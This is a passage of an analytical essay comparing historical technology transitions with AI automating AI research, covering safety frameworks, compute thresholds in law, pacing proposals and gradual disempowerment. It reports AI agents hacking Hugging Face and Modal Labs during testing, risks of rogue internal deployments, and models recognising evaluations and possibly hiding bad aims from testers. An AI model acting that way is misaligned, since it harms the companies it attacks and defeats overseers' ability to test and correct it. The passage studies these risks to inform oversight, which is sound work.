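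Some forecasters expect the pace to keep rising. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would choose its AI researchers without any people over the world's best human researchers without AI.

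A dated prediction like this can test the event account, but it is less solid than the number of methods behind it suggests. Lifland and colleagues use several extrapolations, but the METR assessment was their biggest source of evidence, and some of the others rely on Anthropic's own figures. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4% chance even under their most aggressive model. That error reflects both how quickly the evidence changed and how much the models had missed.

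Several observations would favour a threshold:

- Each generation of models takes less time than the last to achieve the same gain, while staff and computing power for experiments grow no faster than before.
- AI starts to choose research directions well, and its open-ended work improves along with its benchmark scores.
- Other companies that automate their research to a similar degree see a similar acceleration.

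In a gradual transition, progress would settle at a new pace, or rise only as fast as companies added chips. The share of research work that needs people would stop falling, perhaps because people still had to choose which experiments to run. A shortage of chips or electricity would be an especially useful test, because extra computing power could not explain progress that kept accelerating during the shortage.

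Outsiders can't run most of these tests with public data. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Anthropic let METR see some evidence of this kind but redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress and dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

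## What the six cases share and where they differ

Capability, use, institutions and outcomes did not all change abruptly together in any of the six cases. Use changed fast for trams and British coal power, and outcomes changed fast for American factories and mathematics, while other parts of each system changed slowly or have not yet changed. The table has eight rows because the two historical cases each contain two changes that happened at different speeds.

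| Change | From first working version to wide use | What changed abruptly | What set the pace | When safety rules arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric trams | 14 years (1888–1902) | Use | Converting and laying track | Early and local, such as Manhattan's ban on overhead wires |
| Petrol cars | About 30 years (1890s–1920s) | Nothing nationally | Price, roads and the fight over streets | Traffic rules from 1901, vehicle standards from 1966 |
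| Factory electricity | About 35 years (1883–1919) | Outcomes, in the 1920s | Cheap power, new buildings and machines | First national electrical code in 1897 |
| End of British coal power | 12 years (2012–2024), after decades of work on wind power | Use | Spare gas plants, a carbon tax and falling demand | Before the change, which pollution rules helped to cause |
| Driverless taxis | Not yet, 11 years after the first solo ride | Nothing so far | Rare situations and the number of cars | Before service began, through permits |
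| AI in software | About 4 years (from 2022) | Use, and the volume of code | Review, testing and demand for new apps | No general rules; firms rely on their own code review |
| AI in mathematics | Under a year (2026) | Outcomes, measured in solved problems | Computing power, then human reading | Conference rules within months, about authorship rather than safety |
| AI in AI research | About 16 months at Anthropic (2025–2026) | Use, and possibly capability | Computing power for experiments, and research judgement | Mostly companies' own policies so far |

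The AI rows look fast partly because they start late. Mathematics took 70 years if we count from 1956, when the first program to prove mathematical theorems ran. The logistic slope avoids this problem because it measures only the replacement. AI research at Anthropic also changed fastest by far on that measure.

### What the fast changes had in common

The quickest changes used equipment people already had. Electric trams took over horse-tram routes, idle gas plants replaced coal plants, and AI companies searched for proofs on computers they already ran. Cars, by contrast, needed filling stations and better roads, and factories needed new buildings.

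It also helped when established firms wanted the change. Tram companies chose electricity because it cut their costs, and AI companies are the first customers for their own research tools. Germany's electricity industry resisted renewable power, according to Wesche and Hendriks (2026) in *Understanding Sustainability Transitions*. The big utilities lobbied against payments for it in the 1990s, and in 2010 they still produced only 6.5% of it, leaving most of it to households, farmers and other newcomers. Renewables rose from 3.6% of German electricity in 1990 to 44.6% in 2022, a logistic slope of about 0.1 a year. The utilities' reluctance was only one reason for the slow pace, since solar panels were very expensive for most of that time.

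How quickly results could be checked also mattered. A computer can check a proof in hours, and a tram company could soon tell from its accounts whether electricity was saving money, but it will take years to judge driverless taxis' record on fatal crashes. Having to get permission also slowed the taxis, whereas mathematicians didn't need any.

These conditions help a technology spread, but they don't guarantee a large effect. AI coding tools met all four, yet the many new apps attracted few extra users. Wesche and Hendriks describe a similar trade-off between speed and depth in green technology. Solar panels and electric cars are spreading quickly because they fit into existing systems, while car sharing and whole-house insulation, which require people to live or build differently, have stayed small.

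The four conditions were drawn from eight changes and could also fit them by luck, so they need testing on other technologies. Nuclear weapons are a hard test, because the United States had almost none of the necessary plants when it started and still built the weapons in a few years. Enough money can apparently make up for missing infrastructure, at least when a government is both the buyer and the only user.

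### How often does technology jump?

Scholars of transitions mostly study changes that took decades and ended in a new system. They seldom study quick or failed changes, so the long durations in this literature partly result from how they choose their cases.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, has the opposite bias because its researchers searched for jumps. They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then, five years after the last record, a new machine beat it by 200 units. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. They called a discontinuity "large" if it was at least 100 years, and "robust" if it lay clearly outside any plausible extension of the earlier trend.

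AI Impacts (2019) found at least one large, robust discontinuity in 12 of the 38 trends it examined (32%). Because the search began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have had a discontinuity, many from answers to questions on Facebook and Quora, the 32% is closer to an upper limit than to an average. *A prior for technological discontinuities* counts "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. If only a third of those passed AI Impacts' stricter test, the rate would be 8%.

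*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that produced all the large, robust jumps. Nine of them fell between 1858 and 1987. All ten were jumps in what a machine, material or structure could do, such as the height of a pyramid or the speed of a telegraph message, rather than in how people lived. Penicillin did not cause even a ten-year discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis. The base rate therefore applies to the capability curve and provides very little evidence about the other three. AI Impacts also checked two older AI trends, in chess ratings and image recognition, and found no jump of more than ten years in either.

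One of the ten, the steamship *Great Eastern*, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It apparently never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years, so this leap in capability led to very little use. The size of the leap is uncertain because it depends on the trend assumed for earlier ships. It was about 400 years of progress if ships had been growing exponentially, but 11 to 13 years if their growth was already accelerating, which fits the earlier data better. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up also depends on the trend assumed for earlier progress.

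Low base rates favour scepticism about an AI event, but they are only a starting point. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics but warns that they have a poor record of predicting AI capabilities. In 2022, a group of forecasters chosen for their past accuracy gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved this in July 2025.

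### A technology that did arrive as an event

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms in Berlin in December 1938, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. Over roughly the previous thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

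Grace lists four features that may explain it. The bomb drew on a newly discovered source of energy, and the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. By the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build one. And a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so half the material doesn't produce half the explosion. In a discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant objects that physics gets too much of the credit, because producing enough uranium and plutonium was a large part of the achievement. Another replies that one can make any jump look gradual by choosing the right measure and period.

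AI also involves enormous spending, and it may have its own critical mass if AI research becomes self-sustaining. But the understanding did not come late, because people have been discussing an intelligence explosion since 1965.

Even in this case the four curves diverged. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed roughly as many people as the Hiroshima bomb, but it took about 300 aircraft instead of one. AI Impacts found no clear sign that the first bombs were more cost-effective than ordinary explosives. American institutions reacted quickly, and in 1946 Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission. International rules took far longer. An American plan for international control failed at the United Nations that same year, and countries did not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968. By then five countries had the bomb, and the United States alone had nearly 30,000 warheads.

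Supporters of the transition account can point to those 23 years of unfinished institutional work. Their opponents can answer that diplomats spent those years managing a danger that a few thousand scientists and officials had created by 1945. Both points are right, but the bomb is a poor guide to AI's economic effects because it didn't need customers or require businesses to reorganise their work.

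### How a gradual cause gives an abrupt result

Several of the jumps Grace describes came from steady progress. Aeroplanes became faster and flew farther year by year, but they could not compete for the Atlantic record until they could cover about 1,600 miles without landing. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. If the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could have flown that far in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Intercontinental missiles made a similar jump in 1957, and Grace thinks anyone watching rocket speeds could have predicted it. AI's results in mathematics may have followed the same pattern.

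Feedback can also produce a jump. The simplest model is:

dx/dt = h + x − x³

Here *x* is the state of a system, such as how far an industry has reorganised around AI, with negative values for the old way of working. *h* is the outside pressure, such as AI's cost advantage. The *x* term reinforces movement in either direction, and the −*x*³ term keeps *x* within limits. For each value of *h*, the system settles where the right-hand side is zero. In the table, the system starts in its old state and *h* rises slowly.

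| Pressure *h* | Where *x* settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 |
| 0.10 | −0.95 |
| 0.20 | −0.88 |
| 0.30 | −0.79 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 |
| 0.39 | 1.16 |

Raising the pressure *h* from 0 to 0.38 moves *x* by 0.37, and raising it by another 0.01 moves *x* by 1.79. The jump happens because the old resting point, at −0.58, disappears when *h* passes about 0.385, leaving only one near 1.15. This is a fold bifurcation. Lowering *h* doesn't reverse the jump until *h* reaches −0.385. This gap between the two thresholds is hysteresis. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2025) gives a natural example, in which forest turns to savannah when rainfall drops to about 1,500 millimetres a year, but savannah returns to forest only at about 2,000.

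They also show the difference between two terms that people often confuse. The tipping point is the pressure at which the old state disappears, here *h* = 0.385. The threshold is the boundary in *x* between the two states. At *h* = 0.3, the threshold is −0.34, so a sudden shock that pushes *x* from −0.79 past −0.34 will tip the system while the pressure is still below the tipping point. If AI ability is the pressure, what people call a "capability threshold" is a tipping point.

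The jump can also come well after the cause. *x* takes about 26 units of time to reach 1 if *h* rises from 0.38 and stops at 0.39, but fewer than five if *h* continues to 0.5. A society could therefore pass a tipping point and see little change for a long time.

*From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026) adds that a system can tip because a pressure changes too quickly for it to keep up, even if it would have handled the same change at a slower pace. On that view, the speed of AI progress could matter as much as the level it reaches.

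Nobody has shown that the use of AI follows this equation. Before applying it, researchers would have to measure:

- The state and the pressure, for example the share of an occupation's work that AI does and the cost of AI relative to wages.
- The feedback, meaning how much one firm's adoption makes the next firm's more likely. Among Californian households, each new solar roof raises the chance of another nearby by almost a percentage point, as Krueger and colleagues note.
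- Whether similar industries facing the same costs settle into two groups, one using AI heavily and one hardly at all.
- Whether firms go back to their old ways when AI becomes more expensive or fails for a time.

Several pressures, including wages, laws and model quality, would also change at once. Rocha and colleagues point out that the tipping point then becomes a surface made up of all the combinations of pressures that would tip the system.

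A model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows that average readiness would not be enough either. In a group of 100 firms, the first might adopt AI unprompted, the second once one other firm has, the third once two have, and so on, until all 100 have adopted it. If the second firm waited for two others instead of one, adoption would stop at the first firm, although average readiness would have hardly changed.

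In theory, an approaching fold can be detected early, because a system near one recovers more slowly from small disturbances. In the equation, recovery is about ten times slower at *h* = 0.38 than at zero. In a whole-lake experiment, such signs appeared more than a year before the shift was complete. But Krueger and colleagues report that the indicators agreed poorly with one another in five well-documented natural lakes. Some researchers doubt that shallow lakes, the textbook example, have two stable states, because algae seem to rise in step with nutrients over several years. Data on AI use are much sparser than data on lakes, and the US Census Bureau has changed its main question about AI use twice in a year.

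### Does the multi-level perspective explain anything?

Some critics think the multi-level perspective, the framework of niches, regimes and landscape, only redescribes history. Sorrell (2017), in *Explaining Sociotechnical Transitions*, notes that researchers have applied it to steamships, American factories and the rise of rock 'n' roll. When a case doesn't fit, they tend to add a new type of transition instead of testing the framework against a rival, which risks making it so flexible that it explains "everything and nothing". Geels's study of factory electrification, for example, brings in free-market policy, public enthusiasm for electricity and the spread of electric trams. Sorrell objects that the study gives no way to tell which of these were necessary for the transition and which merely happened at the same time.

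Krueger and colleagues say that their paper uses transition theory mostly "through metaphor". It compares a regime to a stable state and lock-in to hysteresis, but has no equation for predicting when one regime will give way to another.

The levels are also hard to define. Geels and Schot (2007), in *Typology of sociotechnical transition pathways*, discuss the criticism that a regime shift at one level can look like a minor change of inputs at another. Britain's exit from coal, for example, ended an industry but left electricity users unaffected. Geels and Schot answer that researchers must first decide which system they are studying, then look for its niches and regime. They also replace the single story of a niche overthrowing a regime with four pathways. In one of these, established firms gradually change the system themselves.

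Geels has also defended the framework's method. He calls the framework a middle-range theory, meaning that it looks for recurring patterns in a particular kind of event rather than a universal law. In *Causality and explanation in socio-technical transitions research* (2022), he argues that standard statistical methods explain transitions poorly because many causes produce them jointly, and that researchers should instead trace the chain of events and look for evidence of each link. Krueger and colleagues mention work that goes beyond single histories, including computer models that reproduce the shift from sail to steam and a comparison of offshore wind in Britain, where it boomed, and the Netherlands, where it stalled.

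This is a reasonable defence of the framework as a way to organise history, but not as a basis for forecasts. In the framework's usual form, a new technology breaks through only when the regime is in trouble or under outside pressure. AI broke through in mathematics within months, although journals and conferences had been working much as usual. A defender could treat the AI investment boom as the outside pressure, or could classify AI as what Geels and Schot call "avalanche" change, which is rare, large, fast and felt in many areas at once. Either answer would save the framework, which is Sorrell's complaint. If AI can count as an avalanche, the framework fits both the event account and the transition account, so it can't help to choose between them.

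But the transition account doesn't depend on it. Its better evidence comes from narrower causes that researchers can test one at a time, as Taalbi and Nielsen did when they simulated an electricity grid built earlier than the real one.

### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

The historical cases have a more basic weakness as a guide to AI. Factory electrification took decades partly because people had to design single-storey factories, retrain machinists and write new job descriptions. An electric motor could do none of this work, but AI may be able to do much of it, as supporters of the event account argue.

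AI has already started on some of the stages after invention, such as reviewing code and helping to check and explain proofs. In these cases the technology is removing its own obstacles, but they are all digital tasks in fields where people were keen to use it.

The bottleneck formula shows roughly how much this could matter. Suppose a transition takes 30 years, with 40% of the time spent on design, planning and training, 30% on construction and 30% on getting people to agree. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the transition takes about 19 years. If construction also goes twice as fast, it takes about 15. Unless people also agree faster, the total can't fall below nine years.

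Sceptics expect agreement and construction to stay slow for four reasons. The first is that people with authority have to approve changes. AI could work out a better way to run a hospital, but managers, unions and legislators decide whether to try it, and some of them would be worse off. This obstacle is weaker where firms compete, because a new company can organise itself around AI without persuading anyone at the old ones. The gains from electric motors similarly came largely in newly built factories.

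Liability is harder to avoid, because someone has to answer and pay for mistakes. Waymo can do this for its taxis because it owns the cars and runs the software. When a hospital acts on advice from an outside company's AI, it is less clear who is responsible, and courts usually settle such questions only after something has gone wrong.

Trust depends on a track record, and it takes a long time to build one for avoiding rare disasters. Rapid improvement can make this harder. Phil Koopman would restart the count of Waymo's safe miles after each major software update, so a system with major updates every month might never accumulate enough miles to show that it is safe.

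Physical construction also takes time. AI may design a power line in an afternoon, but crews still need land, steel and months of work to build it. Robots could eventually do more of this work, but people would have to build the robots first.

AI also gives institutions more to do. STOC's committee, for example, has twice as many papers to judge, and no AI system has yet taken over deciding which ones matter. Whether AI clears the backlog faster than it adds to it will vary by field.

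Researchers could test the objection by timing how long firms take to reorganise after they adopt AI. If AI speeds its own adoption, that delay should shrink with each new generation of models, most of all in work that needs no construction or licence. A shrinking delay would not be enough to prove this, because late adopters can also copy early ones, as British factories did in the 1930s. The fairest test would compare similar firms that start in the same year, some of which let AI plan and carry out the reorganisation while others leave it to people.

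## Alignment and oversight built around a capability threshold

If the event account is right, a few AI companies have to do most of the safety work before one of them builds AI that can run AI research by itself. Companies and lawmakers have already written rules based on thresholds, and in 2026 some company leaders proposed slowing down as AI gets closer to this one. Many of these measures depend on people being able to tell how close AI is to a threshold.

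### Where the effort would go

The first systems able to do AI research without people would matter most, because they would help design and train their successors. AI companies also plan to use AI to speed up safety research, so a system with bad values could undermine the research meant to find its flaws. If each generation has a 95% chance of taking on the values its makers intended, and nobody repairs failures, the chance that the values are still right after ten generations is about 60%. People could improve those odds by catching and repairing failures, but only if each generation lasted long enough for them to do so.

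Testing would also have to start earlier, because a test just before a product launch is too late if the model has already spent months working inside the company. Risks now emerge during development itself, according to *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were still being tested at the time, and they also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

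Some of this earlier checking has begun. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers a review done before staff start using a new model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment looked at the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or control.

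Security matters because anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gets the model without doing the research. The developer's restraint would then achieve little. Anthropic treats protecting its weights as one of several barriers, along with sandboxes (isolated computing environments), reviews of code changes and software that blocks dangerous actions.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

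Several leading developers have published safety frameworks that say what they will do when AI reaches certain abilities. These usually work in four steps:

1. The company names an ability that could lead to severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or automating AI research.
2. It chooses tests or other measurements that should give some warning before a model has that ability.
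3. It applies them to each significant new model.
4. If a model crosses the threshold, or the company can't rule this out, the company adds the safeguards it promised or holds the model back.

The table gives the thresholds for AI research in the frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI had in mid-2025.

| Framework | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company | Stronger security, and a written case that the company has reduced the risk from misaligned goals to an acceptable level |
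| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI can do AI research entirely by itself, or produces a new generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |

Companies can change the rules they wrote, as Anthropic did in 2026 with its threshold for AI research. As Cotra explains, the July version has two conditions. The first is that the company's overall progress in capabilities is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The second is that AI's automation of research is plausibly the cause, rather than extra computing power or other inputs.

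The new threshold is based on how fast the company is progressing, not on what a model can do, as in 2025. Acceleration is closer to what the event account predicts, and it can appear before AI has fully replaced any researcher. But measuring it takes months of data, and by then the company has already used the faster progress to build better models.

### Thresholds in European and Californian law

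Laws need a threshold that officials can check, and lawmakers in Europe and California chose one based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model's capabilities.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can apply the same rules to models below the threshold. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

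California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers above the threshold with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Penalties are at most $1 million per violation, which is very little for companies of this size. The act does not require developers to stop training when a model crosses the threshold.

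If a modern chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 2,900 chips running for 100 days would reach the European threshold, and 29,000 would reach the Californian one. GPT-4 probably passed the European threshold in 2023, so that threshold identifies large models that deserve scrutiny, not the point at which AI becomes dangerous.

Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated as software improves. The computing needed for a given ability has halved roughly every nine months since 2019. If that continues, it will fall 16-fold in three years. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could then be matched by one that takes about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below both thresholds.

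The two laws also treat use inside a company differently. The European Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it is debatable how far the Act covers a model that a company uses only for its own research. California requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. If the decisive change happens inside a laboratory, that duty could matter more than anything the developer publishes when it releases a model.

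### The calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories ask the US government to back international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want to be able to slow down if that becomes necessary, but they did not call for an immediate slowdown. The statement had more than 1,200 signatures a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the total later reached 1,386.

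They wanted government help because each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each gains by continuing while the others wait. The Hugging Face attack had just made the danger more concrete. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the attack had forced the company to pause its training, and that developers might have to slow down so that society could prepare.

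In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on its risks can keep up. In November, he outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

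The outline would also limit how quickly companies can use AI to improve AI. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei wants to prevent "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), in which each model builds the next without people intervening or understanding what it does. But he rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

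Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on improving later ones. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January 2027.

### How much time a wait would buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate that the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research, which drives most of its progress, continues during the delay.

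Waiting periods have a larger effect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence using the same group's model, so its figures and Lifland's don't independently confirm each other.

| Wait before each new model can do AI research | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
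|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Lifland's estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland also generously assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The delays are short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

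The growth model used earlier for AI research helps to explain this. Take the case in which λ and β are both 1, so that the level of AI software, *A*, doubles at regular intervals. If the AI doing the research is always a time τ behind the newest version, then:

dA/dt = g × A(t − τ)

Here *g* is the growth rate without a wait. Software still improves exponentially, but at a lower rate *r*, which solves:

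r = g × exp(−rτ)

If *A* would double every nine months without a wait, a 60-day wait increases the doubling time to 10.3 months, or by 14%. If *A* would double every two months, the same wait increases the doubling time to 3.1 months, or by 55%.

The economics writer Noah Smith titled a November 2026 essay "Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?" It matters a great deal for a policy of fixed waits, because a wait barely affects steady progress but slows a fast loop much more. In the version of the model with β = 0.8, any fixed wait prevents progress from running away to infinity, though progress would still accelerate.

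A company could weaken the limit by improving its models in small steps, none of which counts as "significantly" more capable. The definition of a new model therefore matters almost as much as the length of the wait.

Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. By Gould and Bostock's estimates, a 60-day wait would add only about four months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's 14-day wait almost absurdly inadequate. He optimistically assumes that six more generations separate AI from the most dangerous capabilities, and even then the six waits would total only 84 days.

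Besides the benefit of the total delay, a waiting period gives evaluators time to examine a model before it helps to build its successor, and Lifland thinks it is useful for companies to practise. Fourteen days might be enough to repeat a standard set of tests, but probably not to investigate a surprising result and retrain the model.

### Can anyone see the threshold being crossed?

In August 2026, Anthropic reported in the public version of its *Risk Report* that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, the threshold in its policy. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

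In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The review came out 113 days after 15 July, so a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would have ended by then.

Even then, it was unclear whether Anthropic had met the threshold. That same week, the company said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" it, while Cotra concluded from METR's separate study of Anthropic's progress that it already had. METR's estimate was too uncertain to show whether the true figure was above or below two, and METR did not use the fastest earlier rate as its baseline, as Anthropic's policy requires.

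Both METR and Anthropic judged the risk low, so the late warning did no obvious harm this time. An early-warning threshold is also supposed to leave some margin. But a company progressing twice as fast as expected will use up that margin in half the time, or less if the pace keeps rising.

It is no easier to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold based on what it can do. In February, Anthropic's models were already passing most of its tests of autonomous work. Its conclusion about AI research therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

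Another problem with testing a model's values is that the model may realise it is being tested. AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The result appears with AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which warns that several properties that let people monitor AI are weakening.

A model can consider whether it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. In the worst case, though, a model with bad aims would hide them whenever it suspected a test. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is of this kind, and that such a model would suspect 96% of tests and misbehave in the rest. One clean result would lower the evaluator's estimate only to 9.6%. A hundred clean results would lower it to about 0.2% if the model's chance of missing each test were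 independent of the others, because it would probably have misbehaved at least once. But a model that recognised a whole set of tests could pass them all.

Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that suspicion of being tested affects what they do. By Anthropic's scoring, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three other recent models. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company has given little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Comparing the model's behaviour with and without the internal signs of suspicion would be more informative than counting how often they occur.

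### Enforcement, China and the choice of target

The political scientist David Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the AI industry can't be relied on to restrain itself, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Amodei had compared METR's monitoring with bank supervision, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's November outline would give the government power to block models, which partly answers this objection. Until such a law exists, Anthropic can end its 14-day experiment whenever it likes.

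Amodei defends voluntary action by arguing that good practices spread, because other companies copy whatever attracts talented recruits to Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but adds that Anthropic's effort to stay ahead also draws its rivals into the race to superintelligence. Both agree that any federal law should leave states mostly free to go further, and that complying with it should not protect a careless company from being sued.

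A larger disagreement is over how long a slowdown would have to last. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland expects that aligning superintelligence with high confidence will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown, resuming only if China seemed determined to race regardless. American law might provide enough time if the extra safety work takes only a year or two. But no purely American measure can provide a decade, and if the work takes that long, waiting periods are useful mainly as preparation for a treaty.

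People also disagree about what to regulate. Narayanan has proposed regulating closed-loop AI research instead of compute. In a closed loop, AI would choose experiments, run them and use the results to improve the next AI, with no person making the decisions. Regulating this would target the process that proponents of the event account fear most. It would not restrict large models used for other work, and the rule would not go out of date as software became more efficient.

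However, a closed loop is harder to verify than a number of chips. A company could keep one employee to approve everything the AI proposed and say that a person was in charge. Inspectors would have to decide how much of the AI's work under only high-level supervision counts as closed-loop research. Evaluators inside the company could check whether employees ever reject a proposal and how long they spend on each one.

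Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. This would slow the loop even if nobody agreed whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. However, better algorithms would let companies do more under the same cap, and inspectors would have to distinguish research from serving customers, since the same chips can do both. Narayanan's rule has the better target, but regulators would probably still need limits on computing power to enforce it.

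## Alignment and oversight for a transition spread over years

A slow transition gives people more time to notice and correct mistakes, but they could still lose control of the economy and the state through thousands of separate decisions to let AI do a job, each of which looked sensible at the time. Much of the safety work would then belong to the organisations that use AI, and it would have to continue throughout the transition.

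### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence through many small replacements of people by AI, with no takeover. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that it could happen in roughly five steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers.
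2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in almost all of these roles.
3. Companies and governments that use the substitute gain an advantage, so reluctant ones have to follow.
4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them, and people can no longer apply pressure by withholding their work or money.
5. People who have lost influence in one area find it harder to defend themselves in the others.

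Most people live on wages, and firms make what wage earners want to buy. As AI takes over jobs, people lose both their income and their say in how companies run. Managers might at first ask AI for advice on purchasing, hiring and investment. Later they would let it decide, because checking every decision would make them slower than competitors who don't.

Ideas that badly harmed their followers have tended to die out, because a community needs living, working members to pass its ideas on. AI could write and spread most of what people read, watch and hear without depending on such a community. An ideology hostile to human interests could then survive much longer than before.

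A state funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens less than one funded by taxes on their wages, so it has less reason to keep them represented. AI also gives the state new ways to influence what citizens believe, which makes it harder for them to organise. Officials might rely on AI to recommend laws, draft them and explain what existing law means.

History gives some support to the idea that states neglect people they don't need. Many governments that live on oil revenue are not very accountable to their citizens. But Norway was a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969 and has remained one, so the institutions a country has beforehand seem to matter a great deal.

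Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence would be global and permanent. It could lead to extinction, because people need a large share of the world's resources to live well and might no longer be able to secure it. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Slow causes with sudden endings

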